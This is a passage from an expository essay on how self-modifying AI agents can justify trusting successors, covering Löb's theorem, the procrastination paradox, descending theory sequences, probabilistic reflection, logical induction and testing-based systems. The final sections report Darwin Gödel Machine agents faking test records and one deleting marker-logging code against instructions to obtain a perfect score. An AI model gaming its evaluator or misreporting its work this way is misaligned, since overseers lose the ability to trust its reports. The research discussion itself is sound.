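3. If it waits again, its verifier will have accepted a proof that waiting is as good as pressing, which means that a later version presses the button.
4. By the self-trust axiom, whatever that proof establishes is true. So a later version presses the button.
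5. In both cases the agent achieves the goal, so waiting now is as good as pressing now.

The verifier accepts this, and the agent waits. It finds the same proof at every later step, so it waits forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. It resembles Fallenstein's story of the thesis advisors, except that each version of the agent relies on a later reasoner rather than an earlier one.

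An agent that uses ZFC cannot take the step at line 4. It therefore has no proof that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its fallback action of pressing the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites also blocks endless delay, so anyone who removes it must prevent the delay some other way.

### Checking actions, code and standards

"Verifying a successor" can mean several things, and the obstacle does not affect all of them.

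M could check N's actions one at a time. N would send a proof with each proposed action, and M would check the proof before anything happened at the plant. N could use any logic it liked, because M would rely only on proofs it had checked. But N could then only suggest actions, and it could never act faster than M could check its proofs.

M could check N's code against a specification. ZFC can prove that a program never sends a command to open valve 1 while valve 2 is open, or that a verifier accepts only valid ZFC proofs. Engineers prove such things about real programs, and Löb's theorem does not rule out such proofs. Line 3 of the argument for N is a fact of this kind. A wrong specification or faulty hardware could still cause an accident, as with any verified program.

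The obstacle appears when M has to endorse N's standard of reasoning. N will act on whatever it proves, so M has to conclude that those actions will be good, and that conclusion requires line 4.

M can sometimes avoid that by making safety depend only on code. If N's program includes an interlock that blocks any command to open both valves, M can prove that N will never send one, even if N's logic is inconsistent. But M cannot use an interlock to prove that N will run the plant *well*, because that depends on whether N's conclusions are true.

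### A budget of rewrites

The tower of systems that M's builders considered for its assistant also works for successors. Let T(0) now be ZFC, and let each higher level add the axiom that the level below is sound. If the agent uses T(7) and N uses T(6), line 4 is one of the agent's axioms and the argument works. N can then approve a successor that uses T(5), and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T(0) and can't repeat the argument.

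Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory. The builders could start at T(1,000,000), but an agent that rewrote itself once a second would run out of levels in less than twelve days. An agent that leaves its code alone may still use up levels, because the unchanged agent is also a successor whose later decisions it may have to justify.

An agent that starts at T(ω), above all the finite levels, can wait until its first rewrite to decide how many more it will need, and then choose a successor at T(50) or T(10⁹). But it has to choose some finite number. Higher starting points also allow only finitely many rewrites, because a descending sequence of ordinals always comes to an end.

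### An endless line of sound systems

In Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, the supply of successors does not run out. Call the systems F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. F(n) is PA with one extra axiom:

If the number n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then F(n+1) is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n doesn't code such a proof. So if ZFC is consistent, F(0) proves that F(1) is consistent, F(1) proves that F(2) is consistent, and so on without end. As with the axiom Con, consistency is enough to justify trusting statements of the form "every number passes this test". An agent that uses F(0) can therefore approve a successor that uses F(1), as long as the goal has this form. "The controller never opens both valves" has this form. Fallenstein's example, "do not destroy the world", also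 has it if a bounded calculation can settle whether the world has survived up to any given time.

Each system refers to the next, so the definition looks circular. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, explains that exactly one sequence of systems fits the definition of an earlier sequence of this kind. Fallenstein shows that the present infinite sequence, in which each system endorses the next, involves no contradiction, provided ZFC is consistent.

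1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction.
2. The extra axiom of F(n) then has a false "if" part and adds nothing, so F(n) is equivalent to PA.
3. F(n−1) is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, F(n−2) to PA plus the consistency of that system, and so on back to F(0). ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
4. Lines 1 to 3 are an argument within ZFC. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, F(0) is consistent. This is the same as proving that if F(0) is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
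5. Now suppose that F(0) really is inconsistent. ZFC can confirm this by checking the contradiction, so by line 4 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.
6. So if ZFC is consistent, F(0) is consistent.

The other systems are then consistent too. If F(1) were inconsistent, for example, F(0) would prove both that F(1) is consistent and that it is inconsistent. So all the extra axioms are true, and every system in the line is sound.

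PA can't prove that every system in the line endorses the next one, because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent. The agent can approve its immediate successor without being able to prove in PA that the line continues forever.

Each system proves a little less than the one before it, but Fallenstein points out that the loss stays small. From some point on, all the systems have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a system's strength, because ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever.

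### Why the trust has to stay limited

The claim "a later version presses the button" does not have the form "every number passes this test". Even if no version has pressed the button after a million steps, a later one still might. F(0) therefore doesn't license an agent to wait just because its successor has proved that a later version will press the button.

An earlier sequence of systems, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, had no such restriction, so each system proved the next one sound for every statement. Fallenstein notes that those systems are consistent but unsound, and the button example suggests why. Each agent in an endless line could prove that its successor would either press the button or correctly conclude that a later agent would. Every agent could then leave the job to its successor, and none would press the button, even though each had a valid proof that a later agent would.

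Many ordinary goals fit Fallenstein's restriction if the agent gives less weight to later events. Suppose the next step has weight ½, the one after it ¼, then ⅛ and so on. All the steps after the tenth have a total weight of 1/1,024, so the first ten determine an action's value to within that amount. The claim that an action is at least as good as the fallback then means that, for every pair of cut-off times, the most the action could be worth given the steps up to the first cut-off is at least the value the fallback has accumulated by the second. Each pair can be checked by calculation if the utilities and weights are computable. Fallenstein and Soares use this to extend their argument for N to an unlimited number of rewrites.

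Such a sequence cannot be extended to full trust. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. No computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent systems in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent (Łełyk and Walsh 2025, *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*).

### Letting the successor think but not act

Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second agent look for proofs but forbidding it to act. M can act on those proofs under the repaired licence, so the successor becomes an assistant again. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. M might replace its proof search (the "suggester" in Fallenstein and Soares's terms) any number of times, but never the part that decides which results license an action (the "verifier").

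If the successor, M₂, must act, Weaver uses licences based on the number of times "it is assertible that" appears in front of the goal. M may take an action if it proves that, once it acts, the goal is assertible κ₁ times over. M₂ needs only κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, so M can license the handover.

1. If M activates M₂, then M₂ takes some action.
2. M₂ acts only if it has proved that the goal will then be assertible κ₂ times over.
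3. Whatever M₂ has proved is assertible.
4. So it is assertible that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over.
5. This makes κ₁ repetitions, which is what M's licence requires.

This argument uses line 3 where the argument for N used soundness. Weaver's system can prove line 3 about itself, so all the agents can use the same formal system. Weaver calls this reasoning nonstandard, suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard solution.

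M also has to know line 1. Weaver suggests that M might have a slow method that is sure to achieve the goal and want M₂ only to look for a faster one. But activating a third agent counts as an action, so M₂ could satisfy line 1 by activating one, and that agent could activate a fourth. Nothing in the argument seems to prevent each agent from passing the button to the next forever.

### Accepting a successor that is no worse

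Vladimir Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes comparing the successor with the current program. In the paper's toy model, somebody either offers a program X chocolate or shows it the source code of a program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a *loser*. X can find out at once whether PA proves any given sentence.

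It is easy to write a winner that refuses every successor, or one that accepts only exact copies of itself. Another winner accepts a successor Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner, but for Gödelian reasons it can't accept itself.

Slepnev first considers a rule under which X accepts Y whenever PA proves the sentence B, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This rule makes X accept every Y, even though it sounds reasonable.

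1. Suppose PA proves B. Then X accepts Y.
2. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is a winner. This is B.
3. PA can carry out lines 1 and 2, so it proves □B → B.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, and X accepts Y.

The argument used nothing about Y, which may hate chocolate.

Slepnev's better rule counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. The previous argument now fails. If X accepts Y and X can't lose in eleven steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in ten, but the rule requires that Y can't lose in eleven.

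X accepts itself under this rule, because it can't lose in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. If PA is sound, X is itself a winner. X always accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Then no program it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two, and so on.

That proof uses PA's soundness at every stage, so X's builders can use it but X can't. The builders must trust PA, while X only has to restrict itself to successors it can show are at least as safe as itself. The model also leaves out procrastination, since X has no task to postpone. Slepnev left open how far the idea generalises.

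### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a more ambitious self-modifying system. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. It looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than carrying on. When it finds both, it switches. The replacement can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

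Schmidhuber claims that every such switch is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck by taking a small improvement and missing a larger one. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching already accounts for any better replacement it would find later. If waiting were better, the machine could not have proved that switching was better, "assuming consistency" of its axioms. Schmidhuber adds that such a proof also covers any further self-modifications the switch leads to, so the machine needs no separate levels of reasoning about itself.

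In general, the argument needs more than consistency. Adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent produces no contradiction, but a machine that used the resulting theory might still prove a false claim about which program is better.

Fallenstein and Soares object that a Gödel machine will have great difficulty finding the proofs it needs. They treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain one. If it considers a replacement that will use the same logic to approve later changes, it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

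The fallback causes a second problem. The machine can't prove that its logic is consistent. If the logic were inconsistent, a later search might find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that some replacement was best, and by luck that replacement might really be the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and says that humans can't do much without a proof either. The claim about humans isn't quite right when the Löbian obstacle blocks the proof, because humans who believe that the machine's logic is sound can approve a rewrite that the machine can't. Schmidhuber also gives an example of an easy proof, in which the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine at negligible cost. The Löbian objection may have less force there.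 If the faster machine would do exactly what the slower one would have done, only sooner, one could compare them without asking whether their theorems are true. This would not apply to a successor that reasons in new ways.

### What Fallenstein and Kumar built

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented part of this theory in HOL4, the checker the Milawa and Candle teams used for their proofs. HOL4 already contained a formal description of its own logic, which Fallenstein and Kumar call inner HOL. Their program takes a statement A and produces a HOL4 theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves A, then A". The program is about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

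Each of these theorems assumes a very large universe of sets, one of strongly inaccessible size, in which HOL4 can build a model of inner HOL. An earlier theorem showed that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar's program adds a proof that A means the same inside this model as outside it. Inner HOL cannot itself use the large-universe assumption, so the outer logic is always stronger than the inner one.

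They illustrate its use with an operating system that can replace itself with an update but must never overwrite a certain file. The simple way to keep the system safe is to require a proof that each update is safe, and to check that the update either leaves the replacement mechanism and its proof-checker unchanged or removes the mechanism altogether. The builders then need to establish only once that the checker and its logic are sound. This is close to Weaver's suggestion of restricting what a machine may rewrite.

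If updates may also change the replacement mechanism, the builders need a guarantee that works again after every update. Fallenstein and Kumar use a technique called *model polymorphism*. A version is "safe for t updates" if it and the later versions it permits behave safely through t updates. Before installing a new version, the system requires a proof that, for every number t, the new version is safe for t updates if there are t nested set-theoretic universes. The builders can then reason about the initial system.

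1. Suppose there are t+1 nested universes.
2. The largest one contains a model of inner HOL in which there are t nested universes.
3. Any update that the system accepts comes with an inner HOL proof that it is safe for t updates if there are t universes. So it is safe for t updates.
4. The initial system behaves safely until it installs the update. So it is safe for t+1 updates.

Each update uses up one universe, much as each rewrite used up a level of the tower. But the proof has to work for every t, so it doesn't depend on how many universes are left, and every version can apply the same requirement to the next. The builders still have to assume that there are enough universes for any number of updates. A stronger axiom of set theory, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, provides them, but the operating system cannot prove that axiom.

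Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system for later work. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the implementation had already run into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory, mainly because HOL allows statements that range over many types at once. Their next goal was to build toy agents that reason with model polymorphism. The attempt used a simulated setting called Botworld. According to Kumar, as reported in Creighton's *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), the team built much of the infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype would take, but proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was "a massive undertaking".

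## Does replacing proof with probability or testing remove the difficulty?

M's builders act on their confidence that PA is sound, just as they act on their confidence about pumps and valves. Perhaps the Löbian obstacle affects only machines that require proof, and M could avoid it by using degrees of belief.

Suppose the builders let M act whenever it assigns A a probability of at least 0.999. M assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the claim that whatever its assistant reports as proved is true. When the alert arrives, M assigns A a probability of about 0.9999, so it switches on the controller without needing "if □A, then A" as a theorem.

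Löb's theorem does not block this. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that condition D2 fails when □A means "A has a probability of at least 0.9". If A and "if A, then B" each have a probability of 0.9, B may have a probability of only 0.8, because the two premises can fail on different occasions. The proof of Löb's theorem uses D2 twice, so that proof no longer works.

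But M needs a basis for its figure of 0.9999. It needs one even more if it wants to hand the plant to a successor, N, that will act on its own probabilities. M then has to believe that about 999 in 1,000 of the claims to which N gives a probability of 0.999 are true. M relies on this belief as it would rely on the soundness of a proof system, and since N reasons much as M does, M is also judging its own way of reasoning.

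### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in this result, found by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their system assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol P for those same probabilities.

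Such a system cannot know its own probabilities exactly. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example of a sentence, W, that amounts to "you assign this sentence a probability of less than 30 per cent".

- If the system gave W less than 0.3 and knew it, the system would see that W is true and give it 1.
- If the system gave W more than 0.3 and knew it, the system would see that W is false and give it 0.
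- If the system gave W exactly 0.3 and knew it, W would again be false, and the system would give it 0.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore ask for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, their reflection principle requires that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system can now give W a probability of exactly 0.3. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.3, but it is unsure whether the probability is slightly below 0.3. It correctly gives that possibility a probability of 0.3, because W is the statement that W's own probability is below 0.3.

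The proof that such probabilities exist matches each candidate assignment of probabilities with the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every fact of this form about the candidate. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some assignment belongs to its own set. The proof does not provide a way to compute that assignment.

The system also cannot fully endorse itself, because according to *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a contradiction follows if it gives probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the reflection principle. A short argument shows this for a system that is also certain its probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the usual laws of probability. Let V be the sentence "P(V) is less than 1".

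1. Suppose P(V) is less than 1. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of this. But this is what V states, so P(V) = 1. The supposition therefore fails, and P(V) = 1.
2. A system that is certain that it is coherent and obeys the principle can follow line 1, so it is certain that P(V) = 1.
3. It is then certain that V is false, so P(V) = 0, which contradicts line 1.

Lowering the system's confidence in itself does not help much. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent system that obeys the principle must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and obeys an internal version of the principle. This rules out the hoped-for approach of starting with a little self-trust and building it up by conditioning on that claim, because a system can't condition on a claim that has probability zero. The system's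 builders know that its probabilities are reflective, but the system can't use this fact, much as PA can't use its own soundness.

The principle also does little to constrain beliefs about actions an agent will not take. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement considered an agent that can take 5 dollars for certain or a gamble that pays 10 dollars unless some sentence with a probability of 0.1 is true. The gamble is worth 9 dollars, yet the agent can obey the principle and still take the 5 dollars. The agent is certain that it won't gamble, so the principle allows it to believe that it would probably lose if it did.

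### The button again

The problem of an agent that always leaves the button to a later version also recurs when probability replaces proof. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* works through the case with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely programs are to give certain outputs, even when those programs consult the device. Let B(i) be the claim that version i of the agent, or a later one, presses the button. Version i must press if the probability of B(i+1) is below 1, and otherwise may either press or not.

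1. Suppose B(i) has a probability below 1.
2. B(i+1) can't be more likely than B(i), so it also has a probability below 1.
3. Version i therefore presses the button, and B(i) has a probability of 1. This contradicts line 1.
4. So every B(i) has a probability of 1, and every version is free to wait.

The oracle can consistently answer that the button is certain to be pressed even though no version of the agent ever presses it. The essay adds that Christiano's logic, from which reflective oracles derive, fails in a similar way. Fallenstein suggested restricting the agent to goals that sufficiently late actions barely affect, such as the discounted goals that made an endless line of provers workable. One reader found the paradox hard to take seriously because many ways of reasoning go wrong when an agent can wait forever. That is a fair comment on the button example, but the example also shows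 that a system can be certain about its successors with no basis other than their certainty about one another.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Unlike Christiano's system, it comes with an algorithm, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

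The algorithm runs an imaginary market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each sentence on a growing list. A share pays 1 if its sentence is true, and its price is the probability the algorithm assigns to that sentence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic. The traders are all the programs that can choose their trades reasonably quickly. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

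The market also prices contracts on its own future prices, and these contracts are the basis for the algorithm's self-trust. Suppose a share in φ costs 0.60 today, but a contract that pays next week's price for that share sells for 0.80.

1. A trader buys the share for 0.60 and sells the contract for 0.80.
2. Next week the share costs some amount q. The trader sells it for q and pays q on the contract.
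3. The trader has made 0.20, whatever q turns out to be.

If gaps like this kept appearing, the trader's profits would grow without limit. So in the long run, today's price has to match today's expectation of the later price.

The self-trust theorem goes further. Let Pₙ be the prices on day n, let f(n) be some later day, and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that a fast program can list. Roughly,

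Pₙ(φₙ, given that P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p.

So if the algorithm asks how likely φₙ is, on the assumption that it will later give φₙ a probability above 0.9, the answer is at least about 0.9. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the exact theorem, Eₙ stands for the algorithm's expectation on day n:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[I(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)].

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The function I is a blurred test that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability climbs past p. Without the blur, a sentence similar to W, which says that its own later price will be below 0.3, would be a counterexample to the theorem. If the later price is 0.3 or more, the sentence is certainly false, so its probability on that assumption is 0. With the blur, I is close to 0 when the price is barely above 0.3, and the algorithm learns to expect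 a price extremely close to 0.3.

An M that reasoned this way could form a favourable view of PA that it could never prove. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows with n, the algorithm's confidence that PA has no proof of a contradiction within the limit approaches 1. If PA is sound, the algorithm's probability for Con itself converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

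None of this guarantees anything on a particular day. Demski and colleagues note that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to make them coherent. A trader can also win a large but limited sum without violating the market's rule, so the algorithm can be badly wrong many times before it settles down. If M has to decide on day 1,000 whether to hand over the plant, M's builders cannot use the theorem to determine whether day 1,000 is late enough. The theorem also covers only the algorithm's own later probabilities, so a successor that ran a different algorithm would need another argument.

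### Why Demski prefers probabilistic results

Abram Demski, first author on *Understanding Trust*, has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, that probabilistic solutions look much less suspicious than those devised to get round Löb's theorem, and that maximising expected value describes agents better than proving each action safe. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, show under reasonable assumptions that the system would keep them, and then check what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true. He still thinks Löb-style reasoning could be important for cooperation between agents.

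A correspondent asked Demski whether builders could avoid the problem by keeping the top level of a learning system fixed and letting only the rest improve. Demski doubted it, because if the builders don't know what algorithm the system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

*Understanding Trust* is a first step in his preferred direction. Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, so they respond to each observation in the way they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. The main theorem covers the version in which the agent chooses each response separately.

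Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is the second round and chooses again. It gets 10 dollars for green twice, 5 dollars for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to pick red, it picks red too, so it could gain by rewriting itself to pick green. The theorem has to exclude cases like this. It makes five assumptions in all, which are roughly as follows for M's plant, where the pressure is normal now but may be high later.

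- **Limited Self-Modification:** one rewrite can change M's response to a single other observation, such as high pressure, and can't force further rewrites.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** forcing a response in advance is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and then giving that response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** M expects a later response that it knows only as "whatever comes out best" to be worth at least as much as the best response it can name now.
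- **Action Coordination:** M is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also the one that fits best with its action now.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** M is certain that it will choose by its present rule, though not what it will choose.

The conclusion is that M never strictly prefers a rewrite to every action that leaves its code alone.

1. By fairness, rewriting the response to high pressure is worth the same as some ordinary action now, followed by that response.
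2. This is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and a response later.
3. By faith, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that M's later response will be the one that belongs to the best pair.
4. By coordination, M's usual rule would pick that response anyway.
5. M knows that it will follow its usual rule, so this is just the value of the best ordinary action now.

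### Do the assumptions already contain the trust?

Line 3 matters most. Suppose M currently values venting gas at high pressure at 0.90 and cutting the flow at 0.80. If it leaves its code alone, it will choose its response when the time comes. M might value this option at only 0.85, because the later calculation could go wrong, and it would then do better to force itself to vent. The faith assumption excludes this case by requiring M to value its later choice at 0.90 or more.

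Demski and colleagues criticise the assumption themselves, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They consider it almost a violation of the principle that an agent should not have to predict its successor. However, they prefer it to the coordination assumption in one of their simpler theorems. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it assumes outright that the agent believes its own decisions are good. In the main theorem, M at least has to reason about the rule it will use to choose.

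That is progress, but the assumption concerns only what M expects. An M that badly overestimates its later self also satisfies the assumption and leaves its code alone. The theorem explains why an agent that trusts its own future calculations has no wish to replace them, but the builders can't use it to determine whether those calculations deserve the trust.

An earlier result by Sam Eisenstat, for agents that choose by logical induction, needs a similar assumption. Such an agent eventually expects no gain from letting another fast program make its next few choices, provided that program doesn't consult the agent's own probabilities. The number of choices has to stay fixed because, as it grows, the agent has to trust itself at more steps, and small doubts can add up. For example, a swimmer who would certainly reach a distant island by swimming steadily may still stay on the beach if they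 doubt at each stroke that they will make the next.

*Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces exact faith with an error that learning reduces. If M undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better than leaving the code alone. Under further assumptions, the average error over time goes to zero. But the average can go to zero even if the agent never stops making serious mistakes. An agent that made one on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would make only 20 in its first million days. One version of the result also requires the agent to keep trying, at an ever lower rate, every combination of ordinary actions, including opening both valves at M's plant.

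### Promising a proof later

*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 essay by James Payor, shows that formal proof can also yield self-trust if the requirement is slightly weaker. It returns to Slepnev's programs, which accept or refuse chocolate and successors. A program can't accept itself if its rule is to accept every provable winner.

Payor redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. Let X take the chocolate and accept Y exactly when there is a proof that Y is good.

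1. X takes the chocolate.
2. Whenever X accepts some Y, there is a proof that Y is good, because that is X's rule for accepting.
3. So X is good.
4. Lines 1 to 3 are themselves a proof, so X accepts itself.

X also accepts the program with the older rule. It rejects a program that looks only for a proof that a proof exists, so Payor considers the change brittle.

X's new kind of goodness guarantees that a proof will exist, but somebody has to believe what the proofs establish to conclude that the later programs will take the chocolate. For example, if X has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, it can prove that everything is provable. It therefore counts as good any program that takes the chocolate, even one that accepts every successor, including those that refuse chocolate. The chain then fails at its third member, even though each acceptance follows the rule.

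When a commenter proposed using probabilities here, Payor asked why anyone should trust the probability distribution to be sensible on the safety questions that matter. Logical induction was the best answer Payor knew, but its guarantee still allows a limited amount of error of any kind.

### Estimates that give way to better arguments

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) looks for something between a proof and a guess. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and some arguments about it, and returns an estimate that further arguments may change, whereas no further argument can invalidate a valid proof. If each of two valves is open 1 per cent of the time, and there is no known connection between them, a sensible estimator gives 0.01 per cent as the share of time both are open. If a further argument shows that one sensor opens both, the estimate rises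 to 1 per cent.

The paper's conjecture is that such an estimator might be able to trust itself where a proof system can't. A system that accepts its own soundness has to stand by everything it will ever prove, but an estimator only has to expect that its errors will not lean in a direction it could have predicted. In a 2024 paper, Christiano and other colleagues put the simplest version as an equation. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given the argument π, then

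G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

This form of self-trust is modest and attractive, but so far nobody has found a general estimator with all the desired properties listed in the 2022 paper. Even an estimator that satisfied the equation might be wrong about the valves, because it can make an error without having any reason to expect one.

### Trying the new version out

M's builders could test N instead of looking for theorems about trust. They would run it on a simulated plant, compare its record with M's, and keep whichever did better. Nobody would need a view about N's logic, and a reliabilist might say that such a view was never necessary.

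*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, argues that average scores on test problems are unsuitable for judging self-rewrites that could cause a catastrophe. Each tested rewrite has its own chance of failure. If that chance is one in a thousand, a system that rewrites itself a thousand times has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding failure. Proofs share their axioms, so if the axioms are true, each additional proved rewrite adds no such risk.

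A commenter on Payor's essay suggested letting the permitted risk shrink with each successor, so that the total stays small. If the first handover may fail one time in 1,000, the next one time in 2,000 and so on, the risks never add up to more than 1 in 500. Testing alone can hardly establish that the risks are this low. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. By the twenty-first handover, the builders would need about three billion. If the permitted risk shrank more slowly, they would need fewer trials, but the number would still have to grow forever. The trials would also have to resemble whatever the plant did next.

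### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Testing, unlike proof, has nevertheless produced working systems. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. The original Gödel machine was designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile, while the Darwin version makes the change and then measures the result.

It starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. Only the code around the model changes.

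1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last step lets a mediocre agent become the ancestor of a good one. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These gains came from changes such as finer editing tools and generating several solutions, then choosing among them. Today's agents score far higher, but mostly because of better models.

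Later systems changed how the search works. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform. Their system rates an agent by its descendants' performance, and it got better results with less computing time. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, also lets the system edit the procedure that produces its edits.

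Scores can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose 80 versions are equally good, each able to solve 40 per cent of all possible tasks. If the builders test each on 50 random tasks, the best score will usually be about 57 per cent by luck alone. A second test on fresh tasks would expose this, as long as the builders did not also use that test to choose between versions.

The builders also decided that these tasks were the ones that mattered, reasoning that an agent that is better at programming should be better at reprogramming itself. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't establish it. SWE-bench counts a solution as correct if it passes certain tests, so an agent isn't penalized for writing confusing code or misreporting what it did. The benchmark has the role that PA had for M, because it determines what the system will treat as a good reason for changing itself. The system could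 help design a better benchmark, but somebody would still need grounds for calling it better.

### When the evaluator is within reach

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that some of their agents claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not, and wrote fake records of the results. These records became part of the same agent's context, and the agent then wrongly concluded that its changes had passed the tests. The team tried to use the machine to fix the problem. They added special markers to the output of real tool use so that a scoring program could spot the fakes, and rewarded agents for avoiding them. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said not to change it, and got a perfect score because the scoring program could no longer detect fakes.

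The agent changed the evidence that the scoring program relied on, without touching the program itself. Keeping an evaluator out of a system's reach therefore means protecting the evaluator's sensors, logs and host machine as well as its code. The team noticed the change because they had kept every version and could compare them.

In theory, an agent need not want to tamper with its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that optimal policies are essentially non-modifying if the agent's beliefs and the utility it assigns to outcomes do not depend on its modifications. Such an agent would see no benefit in deleting the markers, because it would judge the change by its present goal of having fewer fake test results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, however, selects for whatever number the scoring program prints after the change. If 30 of 100 records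 are fakes, an honest repair that removes 20 of them raises the score from 70 to 90, while deleting all the markers raises it to 100.

Builders can prevent that by making the evaluator impossible for the system to change, but then the system can't correct it either. Suppose M's evaluator checks the pressure once a minute, and N proposes to check it every second. M's evaluator would show no benefit from the change, because it doesn't measure the pressure between its own readings. N's evaluator would rate N's gentler control of the valves as a clear improvement. An engineer can see that N's evaluator is probably better, because a tank can burst in less than a minute. M can reach the same conclusion only if it has some idea of what the readings are for.
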